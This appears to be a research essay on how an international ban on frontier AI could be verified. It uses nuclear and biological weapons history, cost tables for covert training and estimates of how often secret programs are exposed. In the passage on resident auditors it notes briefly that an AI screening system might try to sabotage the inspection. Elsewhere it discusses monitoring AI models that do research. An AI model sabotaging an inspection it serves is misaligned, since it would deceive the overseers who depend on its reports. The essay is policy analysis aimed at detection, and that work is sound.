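Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight would expose or discourage hidden projects, twelve would monitor organizations that declare themselves, and five would check what declared chips are doing. The last three would keep algorithms, data and research-capable AI from spreading.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar program for secret AI projects, with anonymous channels and asylum for the informant's family. A hidden government laboratory is unlikely to pay a fine, so the regime would need another way to fund the rewards.

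Inspectors could also interview researchers about their work since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment. But if that country were running a secret project, the researcher would have to expose it in front of the people most likely to punish them.

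Scher proposes resident auditors for companies that declare themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under MIRI's treaty, OpenAI might switch to only building products with existing models, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside the company to confirm that it was not developing better ones.

A few auditors cannot read all of a company's code, so an AI system would screen it, along with experiment logs and research documents. To protect trade secrets, the system could show the auditors only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. The auditors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code. They would also have to trust the AI system, though the company might trick it or the system itself might try to sabotage the inspection.

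MIRI's list of approved training methods could also expose hidden research. A secret team might develop a method on a few hidden chips, then reveal itself by using the method at full scale in a declared data center.

Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms apply to organizations or chips that inspectors already know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find covert projects.

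### What happened to nuclear secrets

In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began the Nth Country Experiment by asking two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. A third joined in 1965. According to the National Security Archive (2025), they could communicate with the committee overseeing the experiment only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give them hints. After about three person-years of work they had a plutonium bomb design. A Livermore scientist told them it would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

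The experiment may prove less than people often claim. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the declassified record contains no clear evidence that the design would have worked. Livermore's reviewers, who had better computer programs, got different numbers from the team's and thought the team was too confident about the expected yield. Designing the bomb was also cheaper than producing the plutonium. According to the project's report, a reactor and processing plants for the plutonium would cost $60 million and need several hundred people to run them.

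Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium, but a secret project can buy them, and many are already in private hands. AI researchers can also test their ideas more discreetly than nuclear weapons designers can. A new nuclear state could not be sure its design worked without an explosion that other countries might detect, while an AI team can try an idea on eight chips and, if it fails, try another the same week.

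The American government also tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author, Howard Morland, said all the information came from unclassified sources, but Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March 1979. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

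The ban lasted about six months. Scientists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret, and seven newspapers printed the letter after the government classified it, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. A Wisconsin newspaper then printed another letter, by private citizen Charles Hansen. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped the case the next day. The legal fight had made other people want to find and print the secret. An AI regime could expect the same reaction if it tried to suppress a paper whose main idea was short enough to fit in a letter.

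Practical skill proved harder to spread than documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), concludes that a lack of tacit skill slows a weapons program but probably doesn't stop it. At the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 fully experienced designers, and training one took about ten years. Livermore's first two test devices failed, although its designers had access to everything the older laboratory at Los Alamos had written down. Even with stolen American plans, the Soviet Union needed four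 years to build the industry and learn the skills for a bomb.

Missing a small detail can cause much of the delay. Carrigan (2007) recounts in *Learning to build the bomb* that Iranian centrifuges kept destroying themselves until engineers discovered that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. Iran solved the problem without foreign help, but probably lost weeks.

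Such delays would help an AI regime if its inspectors were likely to find a secret project in the extra time. I expect the delays to be shorter in AI, because mistakes set a project back less and skills tend to get built into tools. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a few gifted technicians and now runs on a machine that laboratories buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument applies best to a halt lasting decades, during which today's researchers would retire without successors. Even then, AI models that had learned the methods could preserve some of the skill.

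### Finding other work for the experts

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid for civilian research there so that weapons scientists would not sell their skills abroad. Ball and Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, 21 percent would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 percent among scientists with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. The grants may explain the difference, but scientists who won them may already have been less inclined to leave. The survey excluded institutes under Russia's atomic energy ministry, which refused access.

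Some of the money went to people other than the weapons scientists it was meant for. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined American-funded projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. Some institutes used the program to recruit young scientists, which helped keep the institutes running.

The mass departure that governments feared never happened, even though the programs made slow progress. Carrigan argues that this was because states with successful nuclear programs almost never recruited foreigners for important work, and instead sent their own people abroad to train. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites, while Western governments were watching for Russians going to Iran.

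An AI regime could pay leading researchers to do permitted work, such as medical applications or safety evaluations. This would cost much less than frontier companies spend on chips. The regime would also have to monitor who learns from these researchers, because a student who spent two years in a permitted laboratory could take home the skills needed for forbidden work.

### When AI does the research

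All of this assumes that AI research needs people with scarce skills. In 2025 MIRI's researcher thought AI was not good enough to drive progress, but newer evidence suggests it may now be. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks while a coding agent ran them. Claude used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

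A secret project with the weights of such a model could run many copies of it as researchers. If a useful model had 70 billion parameters, 16 H100s at 10 percent utilization could run about 230 copies, each producing 50 tokens a second. The best models may be much larger, and the copies would need the same chips for their experiments. But they would not need salaries or visas, and they could not be persuaded to inform on the project by an offer to move their families abroad. Scher notes that once AI can do the work, a project needs only computing, whereas before it also needed experts.

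A regime could try to prevent the development of models that can do AI research. Scher's examples include limiting computer code to 5 percent of the training data and rejecting models that score too well on AI research tests. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and a rule made now would come too late for models that already do research. The regime would have to protect those models' weights and stop people from using them for restricted research on declared chips.

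Monitoring AI models also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. Under present law, a model has no rights that inspectors would violate by recording everything it does or stopping it at any time. But its users do have rights, and one of Scher's mechanisms would monitor what they write by having automatic classifiers check every prompt and answer for restricted research.

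### Secrecy or full publication

Plan A would share AI know-how instead of containing it. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, nearly everything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and experimental results, would be open to everyone, and anyone could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

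The blog's writer, who works at METR, thinks open research would make many rules almost trivial to verify. Outside evaluators now have to guess in advance which questions to ask a company, then wait while its lawyers review the answers. If research were open, competitors' scientists could look for themselves and object to anything that broke the spirit of a rule, even if nobody had foreseen it. Secrecy makes such checks much weaker. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might speed up other developers.

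The writer admits that publication would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and give away much of the American lead over China. It would also give every new method to a secret project, which would publish nothing in return. Plan A therefore depends heavily on limiting hidden chips. Under MIRI's halt, legal researchers would produce few new capability methods, so publishing their work would reveal less. The companies' existing secrets would still be worth guarding, and auditors could examine those without making them public.

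### Civil liberties

A ban on research restricts speech, since much AI research consists of writing and sharing ideas and code. Enforcing it could also restrict where experts may work and require monitoring software on their computers. The measures Scher lists include secured offices without personal devices, lie detectors, sting operations and review of papers before publication. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could try to silence a critic who owns a few graphics cards by investigating them for restricted research.

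In the *Progressive* case, Warren gave the strongest argument for restricting speech, which is that a court can correct a wrongful ban on an article but nobody can undo a nuclear war. The same reasoning supports restricting AI research if superintelligence could kill everyone. It is weaker where the restrictions are also hard to reverse, as they might be if a surveillance system that operates for decades helps a government stay in power. Warren also had a specific article to judge, whereas nobody can say which AI paper would bring superintelligence closer.

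A regime could limit the harm by choosing less intrusive methods. Whistleblower channels intrude on almost nobody, and automated review can keep people from seeing most of the material. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches. Many people with security clearances already accept monitoring at work, and most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

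These protections work best if the regime watches a few thousand specialists at known companies. Barnett's results suggest that watching only them would not be enough, because a university department or a small firm could do useful restricted research on one machine. A ban would also impose monitoring on scientists whose work was legal when they entered the field, whereas people with clearances chose jobs that required them. An independent judge could protect these scientists in some countries, but a government that controlled its own courts and police could describe its domestic surveillance as treaty enforcement without asking the international judge.

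## Who might build frontier AI in secret

The number of people a regime must watch depends on who could make a serious attempt. Scher plans for secret government projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics with few resources. States outside the agreement, very rich individuals, and criminal or extremist groups might also try. The entries below are rough judgments.

| | Money | Chips | Expertise | Protection from police | Likely motive |
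|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State inside the regime | Billions a year | A hidden stock, plus declared chips it could seize | Its own researchers | Complete, since it runs the police | Military advantage, or fear that a rival is cheating |
| State outside the regime | Millions to billions a year | Few, many of them smuggled | Little, unless it recruits or steals | Complete at home | Security, prestige |
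| Company with chips and staff | Billions a year | Up to a million or more, mostly known to others | The best available | None, unless its government helps | Profit, or belief that it would be more careful than others |
| Very rich individual | Up to hundreds of billions, mostly in shares | None, unless a company provides them | Whatever money can hire | Lawyers and influence | Ambition, ideology |
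| Criminal or extremist group | Millions to billions | Whatever the black market offers | Very little | Corrupt officials, or territory the police avoid | Profit for most criminals, destruction for a few extremists |
| Scattered researchers | Thousands to a few million | Dozens, or pooled consumer cards | Some | None | Curiosity, ideology |

### States

A member state is the most capable kind of violator, because it has chips, scientists and control of the police. MIRI's draft agreement requires a state that withdraws to spend twelve months helping the other members neutralize its AI chips, but a state that withdrew to race for frontier AI would have little reason to comply.

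States outside the regime would be free of its rules but have far fewer chips. MIRI expects a coalition led by the United States and China to deny them new ones, and thinks a state short of chips would need many years of research to make up the difference with better algorithms. Researchers could shorten that time by moving to such a state. MIRI's draft therefore forbids people in member states to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and anyone who emigrated to do such research would risk arrest. MIRI cites the sanctions and sabotage used against North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

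### Companies

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than a million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One percent of OpenAI's chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 41 hours.

The company's accounts would not reveal such a run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other work that outsiders rarely see. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $1 million and $2 million, less than 0.05% of the budget. A run at the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, 10²⁷ FLOP, would cost between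 $1 billion and $2 billion, and an auditor would probably ask about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they would also have to hide a secret project from those companies. Google and Meta mostly own their chips. Power bills would help expose an undeclared data center but not a secret training run inside a declared one, where the chips would be drawing power anyway. Investors and lenders would also be more likely to notice a new data center than a secret run, since loan agreements don't list training runs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, for example, used public disclosures to identify nearly $50 billion of debt associated with Anthropic's expansion.

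Staff are a bigger risk to the company because some of them must know what a run is for. Scher suggests making five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would be cheap, though Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary, who could presumably choose employees who knew nothing about the research. Still, if lying carried criminal penalties, as it does for American executives who certify false financial reports, a manager would have a personal reason to refuse to take part.

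The company would also have trouble profiting from its secret. During a halt, it would have to explain any product that suddenly improved, and Scher proposes that inspectors test models for such gains. The company could avoid the tests by using the model only internally, but then it would have no sales to pay for the work.

A company acting alone could probably hide a small forbidden training run if nobody was monitoring its chips. Hiding years of frontier development by hundreds of people would be much harder. If its government helped, the company would in effect be running a state project, with the state's protection.

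### The very rich

The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. The Standard reported in *Elon Musk tops new Forbes billionaires list with worth of US839b* that Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in 2026. In theory, then, thousands of people could pay for such a run.

A single training run is a small part of the cost of frontier development. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center, which would hold roughly a million H100-equivalents, would cost $38 billion up front. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes serving customers.

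On December 1, 2026, ten people had at least $150 billion each, including Elon Musk with $890 billion, according to Forbes figures in InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Any of the ten could afford the data center. But eight of them made their fortunes at companies that develop AI or that supply or rent out the machines it runs on, and all ten are American citizens. Inspectors would therefore already be watching most of the individuals best able to pay for a secret project. Much of their wealth is also in shares, and it is hard to sell billions of dollars' worth unnoticed.

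A poorer billionaire might copy the leaders instead. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and its competitor Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu reason that followers should need fewer experiments because they can see what worked for others. MiniMax fits this idea, since 23 percent of its spending went to final training runs. But Z.ai's share was 12 percent, close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

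Besides buying chips, a billionaire would have to pay research staff, who accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs in an earlier Epoch AI study of frontier models. The billionaire would have to recruit these people without advertising, and each one who turned down the job would know about the project.

### Drug cartels and doomsday cults

A commenter on MIRI's post about secret projects asked how the treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels have plenty of money, are interested in unusual weapons and have survived decades of attempts to destroy them. The commenter argued that if everyone else stopped, cartels would see superintelligence as a way to gain a decisive advantage. The commenter added that chips nobody could legally use would be available to take, and that a surprising number of AI researchers would defect in a "prohibition world".

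One of the treaty's designers replied that the chips would not be idle, because owners could keep running existing models on them under inspection. The designer also argued that governments would crack down on chip smuggling as they do on smuggling of materials for weapons of mass destruction. Few people have the necessary expertise, the designer added, and social pressure and law enforcement would discourage most of them from joining a cartel. The designer still called the problem non-trivial and expected the legal market for chips to be weaker than it is today. A weaker market would also make second-hand chips cheaper for a cartel.

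A cartel could probably get some chips. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, and cartels have long experience of getting around supply controls. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies armed groups at the Brookings Institution, says in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that when China restricts an ingredient for synthetic drugs, Chinese sellers switch to one that is still legal and include a recipe.

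The argument that criminal groups would want to build frontier AI is weaker. According to Felbab-Brown, most criminal groups want to control the government rather than replace it, and the large Latin American ones have kept their violence inside their own countries. India's D-Company was the only major criminal group she could name that had carried out terrorist attacks abroad. She expects armed groups to use AI for hacking, impersonation and making weapons with fewer people. They can do much of that with existing models, so a cartel would have little reason to spend years developing a better one. That could change if superintelligence began to look cheap and controllable.

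Some extremists have wanted destruction for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, trained scientists and, by most accounts, hundreds of millions of dollars. It spent years trying to make biological weapons. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded from the cult's failure that such weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had claimed.

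The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen, but a plant meant to produce sarin by the ton never worked properly. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of both programs led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, draws partly on interviews with members in prison. At the study's launch, Danzig explained the difference between the programs by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

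Aum's record mostly supports MIRI's reply, because the cult's money and devotion did not make up for its lack of skill. Training a frontier model takes hands-on skill, as growing bacteria does, while fine-tuning an existing model is closer to following a recipe. But the police didn't stop the cult in the nine months between its attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo. Its biological program failed without outside intervention, and it might have succeeded with better tools. An AI model that can diagnose a failing training run could supply some of the skill that a group like Aum lacked.

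### The A. Q. Khan network

A group that lacks skill can also try to buy it. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor on centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and took designs home for Pakistan's weapons program. From the late 1980s until 2003, Khan and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and a company in Dubai arranged shipments. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge components. Khan confessed on television four months later and received a pardon. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute.

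This case is better evidence for the commenter's view than Aum is. For about fifteen years, export controls in several countries failed to stop a private network from selling some of the most closely watched equipment in the world. A similar network for AI could sell smuggled chips together with stolen model weights and advice on training. Customs officers might find the chips, but the weights could be sent electronically.

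Khan's buyers still had to do much of the work themselves. Libya received thousands of parts and a bomb design but never had a working enrichment plant. Iran built one, but it took many years and a large state program. All the known customers were states, and Khan himself depended on a government laboratory. A similar network would therefore be most useful to a state outside the regime, which could provide buildings, electricity and engineers but could not easily obtain chips.

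### Using someone else's model

Building a frontier model is much more expensive than modifying one. These are the computing costs alone, using Denain and Wu's prices for *s1* and for the run at MIRI's limit:

| Activity | Example | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | *s1* | $10–20 |
| Teaching an existing model to reason | DeepSeek's R1 | $294,000 |
| Pretraining a strong model with efficient methods | Magic's 2026 run | About $500,000 |
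| Training up to MIRI's limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1–2 million |
| Following the frontier for a year | MiniMax, Z.ai | $141–216 million |
| Working at the frontier for a year | OpenAI in 2024 | About $5 billion |

Almost anyone in the first table could afford the top row of this one. The models available to modify are not far behind the best. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. A criminal can remove such a model's safeguards, or rent a better model under a false name. Someone who steals a company's best weights needs skilled hackers and enough chips to run the model, but doesn't need the billions the company spent developing it.

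Most illicit modification of models is ordinary crime rather than an attempt at superintelligence, and a regime that treated every case as a serious breach would overwhelm its inspectors. The exception is the theft of a model that can do AI research, and protecting the weights of such models matters more than policing any cartel's chips.

### Who is a danger now

States that hold many chips could already build frontier AI in secret, and so could companies that rent or own many chips, especially with their government's help. A few individuals could too, mainly because they control such companies. A capable state outside the regime could quickly gain this ability if it stole a model that does AI research and had enough chips to run it.

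Cartels, cults and scattered researchers can already afford to exceed MIRI's limit, but that limit is below the danger level. Scher expects rogue academics to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI. Some might reveal themselves by publishing their results or organizing events.

These groups matter more as costs fall. An article in Persuasion, an online magazine, warns that terrorists and other small groups could eventually build superintelligence if the necessary resources keep shrinking. Suppose building it would cost $100 billion today. If the cost fell by a factor of three each year, which is MIRI's assumption for computation, it would reach $1 billion in a little over four years and $10 million in a little over eight. The possible builders would include thousands of billionaires at $1 billion and many groups the size of Aum at $10 million. If a halt on research slowed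 the decline to a factor of 1.5 a year, the cost would reach those levels after about 11 and 23 years.

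## Secret weapons programs that escaped inspectors

States are the most capable potential violators of an international monopoly, and several have already hidden large weapons programs, some for more than a decade. The Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all joined treaties that restricted the work they were hiding.

### The Soviet biological program

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

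Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The program came to include 40 to 50 research and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. Part of the program belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization.

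In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States accused it of violating the Biological Weapons Convention the next year, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson could not interview families in the city until after the Soviet Union collapsed. It found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

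The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the program was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992 and added detail.

FAS says 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. Suppose 1,000 people knew enough to expose the program. Between 1975, when the convention took effect, and 1989, one of them defected. That is one defection in about 14,000 person-years, or 0.007 percent per person per year, 140 times lower than the 1 percent used earlier to illustrate how informants might expose a data center. At that rate, a secret AI project with 200 knowledgeable staff would have a 1.4 percent chance each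 year of producing an informant. A rate based on one defection is very uncertain. The Soviet Union also rarely let such people travel, though a state running a secret AI project could keep its scientists at home too.

The program continued after its exposure. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the program, repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. Talks on access to the military laboratories broke down in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

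### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise by inspecting nuclear sites and measuring the material there. Thome (1992), who served on the agency's inspection team after the 1991 Gulf War, writes that the known information about Iraq had come only from inspectors' twice-yearly visits to the Tuwaitha research center.

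Iraq was meanwhile running a secret program, partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited. From 1982 it worked on electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. Uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, is slightly lighter than the more common uranium-238 and curves more tightly, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then abandoned the method as inefficient, and foreign analysts were mostly watching for newer technology. The machines need a lot of electricity, but Iraq brought it to its plant at Tarmiya through buried cables, so satellite images showed no large substation beside the building.

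Dillon, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency's Iraq inspections in the late 1990s, writes that by January 1991 Iraq had plants preparing uranium for enrichment on a production scale. Western governments knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, and President George H. W. Bush cited this as a reason for the air campaign. But they had badly underestimated the program. According to the US Air Force's official survey of the war, the target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

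Iraq's defeat gave the inspectors much wider powers. FAS reports that Iraq's April 1991 declaration still left out the magnetic separation plants and the sites for developing the weapon. An Iraqi defector described the missing plants, and laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages who had been held at Tuwaitha. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying separation equipment out of a military base while guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July but denied that it was for weapons. In September, inspectors seized documents on the weapons program in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

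The agency found no sign that Iraq had succeeded in making a weapon, according to the Acronym Institute. But four years of unusually intrusive inspections missed Iraq's 1990 crash plan to build a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel. Iraq disclosed the plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. These surprises made American analysts slower to believe Iraq's denials in 2003, which were true.

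### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's original safeguards were not designed to find secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) collects several explanations. The negotiators reportedly thought most countries could not master the whole process of making nuclear fuel, and doubted that governments would accept broader inspections. They also reportedly expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret sites, an assumption that Iraq disproved.

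In 1997 the IAEA responded by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A country that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuges and similar equipment, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, though the government may offer a nearby location if it cannot provide access.

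Baker finds no known major failure under the protocol but calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work. Evaluating countries under it is also slow. In 2021, the agency had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with both the protocol and ordinary safeguards in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their design documents, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for declared data centers to make sure they have no hidden rooms full of chips. This would help against a state that hid chips beside its declared ones, as Iraq hid laboratories beside declared ones.

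### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, while a bomb takes several kilograms. The inspectors took samples at its plant in Yongbyon and worked out when the separation had happened.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, and then it starts to build up again. After t years,

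americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Inspectors could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was missing. In the early 1990s the CIA estimated a 50-50 chance that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, which might have settled the question. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States, but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

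By then North Korea was also pursuing uranium enrichment, with centrifuges and designs from the Khan network. The United States accused it of this in 2002, and North Korea denied having an enrichment program. Outsiders could not establish how far the work had advanced until November 2010, when North Korea showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, the country's most closely watched nuclear site.

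### Iran

Iran began secret work on centrifuges in 1985, while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that the government was building a large nuclear plant near Natanz. Inspectors who went there in February 2003 found an underground hall designed for about 50,000 centrifuges.

Building the hall did not clearly break the rules, because Iran's agreement required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had broken the rules by secretly testing centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran did not let inspectors take samples there until August 2003, after it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come from abroad on second-hand equipment, and the IAEA later found that most of the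 highly enriched particles were consistent with this explanation.

Iran then built a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. It had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about the plant in a short letter, and four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the plant's purpose and location. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years, and Iran had apparently learned that the plant was no longer secret.

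Iran applied the protocol again from 2016 to 2021. Baker recounts that inspectors took samples at three undeclared locations in that period and found particles of man-made uranium at all of them. Tips from other governments had led inspectors to at least some of these locations.

Syria and Libya also hid nuclear work from the IAEA while under ordinary safeguards. The political scientist Vipin Narang says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that Syria came within weeks of finishing a reactor before Israel bombed it in 2007. Libya revealed its centrifuge program in 2003, after a ship carrying parts for the program was seized.

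### How the programs came to light

The starting dates below are approximate.

| Secret program | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the convention took effect | 1989 | 14 | A defector |
| Iraq's magnetic separation | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
| North Korea's plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Sampling |
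| North Korea's enrichment | 1997 | 2002 | 5 | American intelligence |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group, then sampling |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |

Routine inspections were the first to expose a violation only in North Korea in 1992, where inspectors were already inside the building. Elsewhere, inspectors mostly confirmed what somebody else had reported. Their confirmation was still valuable because other countries trust an international agency's samples more than a rival's accusation. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) identifies knowing where to look as the main problem in finding undeclared stocks.

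The seven programs stayed hidden for a combined 57 years, which works out to about a 12 percent chance of exposure per year. At that rate, an AI project that needed two years would have a 77 percent chance of finishing before anyone exposed it. That estimate may be too high for an exclusive regime, which would search harder than anyone searched for most of these programs. Intelligence agencies also knew about some of the programs before the public did.

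### Programs missing from the record

The table contains only programs that came to light. If others stayed secret and ended quietly, the true exposure rate was lower than the table suggests. Baker doubts that many secret programs succeeded, because a country that wants to deter enemies or gain prestige has a reason to reveal its weapons. New leaders also sometimes disclose what their predecessors did. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them. It had not yet joined the NPT when it built them, and Narang calls it the only country to have kept a weapons program hidden to the end. This reasoning about nuclear weapons is less reassuring for AI, because news of a secret superintelligence might come too late to matter.

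The record also leaves out programs that governments never started because they expected to be caught. In about fifty years, no country is known to have tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under the IAEA's standard safeguards. The agency measures a random sample of containers and aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. If a country took material from 50 of 1,000 containers, measuring 50 at random would detect the diversion 93 percent of the time. Governments that wanted a bomb avoided that risk by building secret sites, so the known failures are concentrated where monitoring was weakest.

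The number of past attempts is also too small to show that the success rate is as low as an exclusive regime needs. By one count that Baker cites, seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the NPT as non-nuclear states. None obtained them while still a member, although North Korea did after it left. No successes in seven attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 35 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 attempts without a success.

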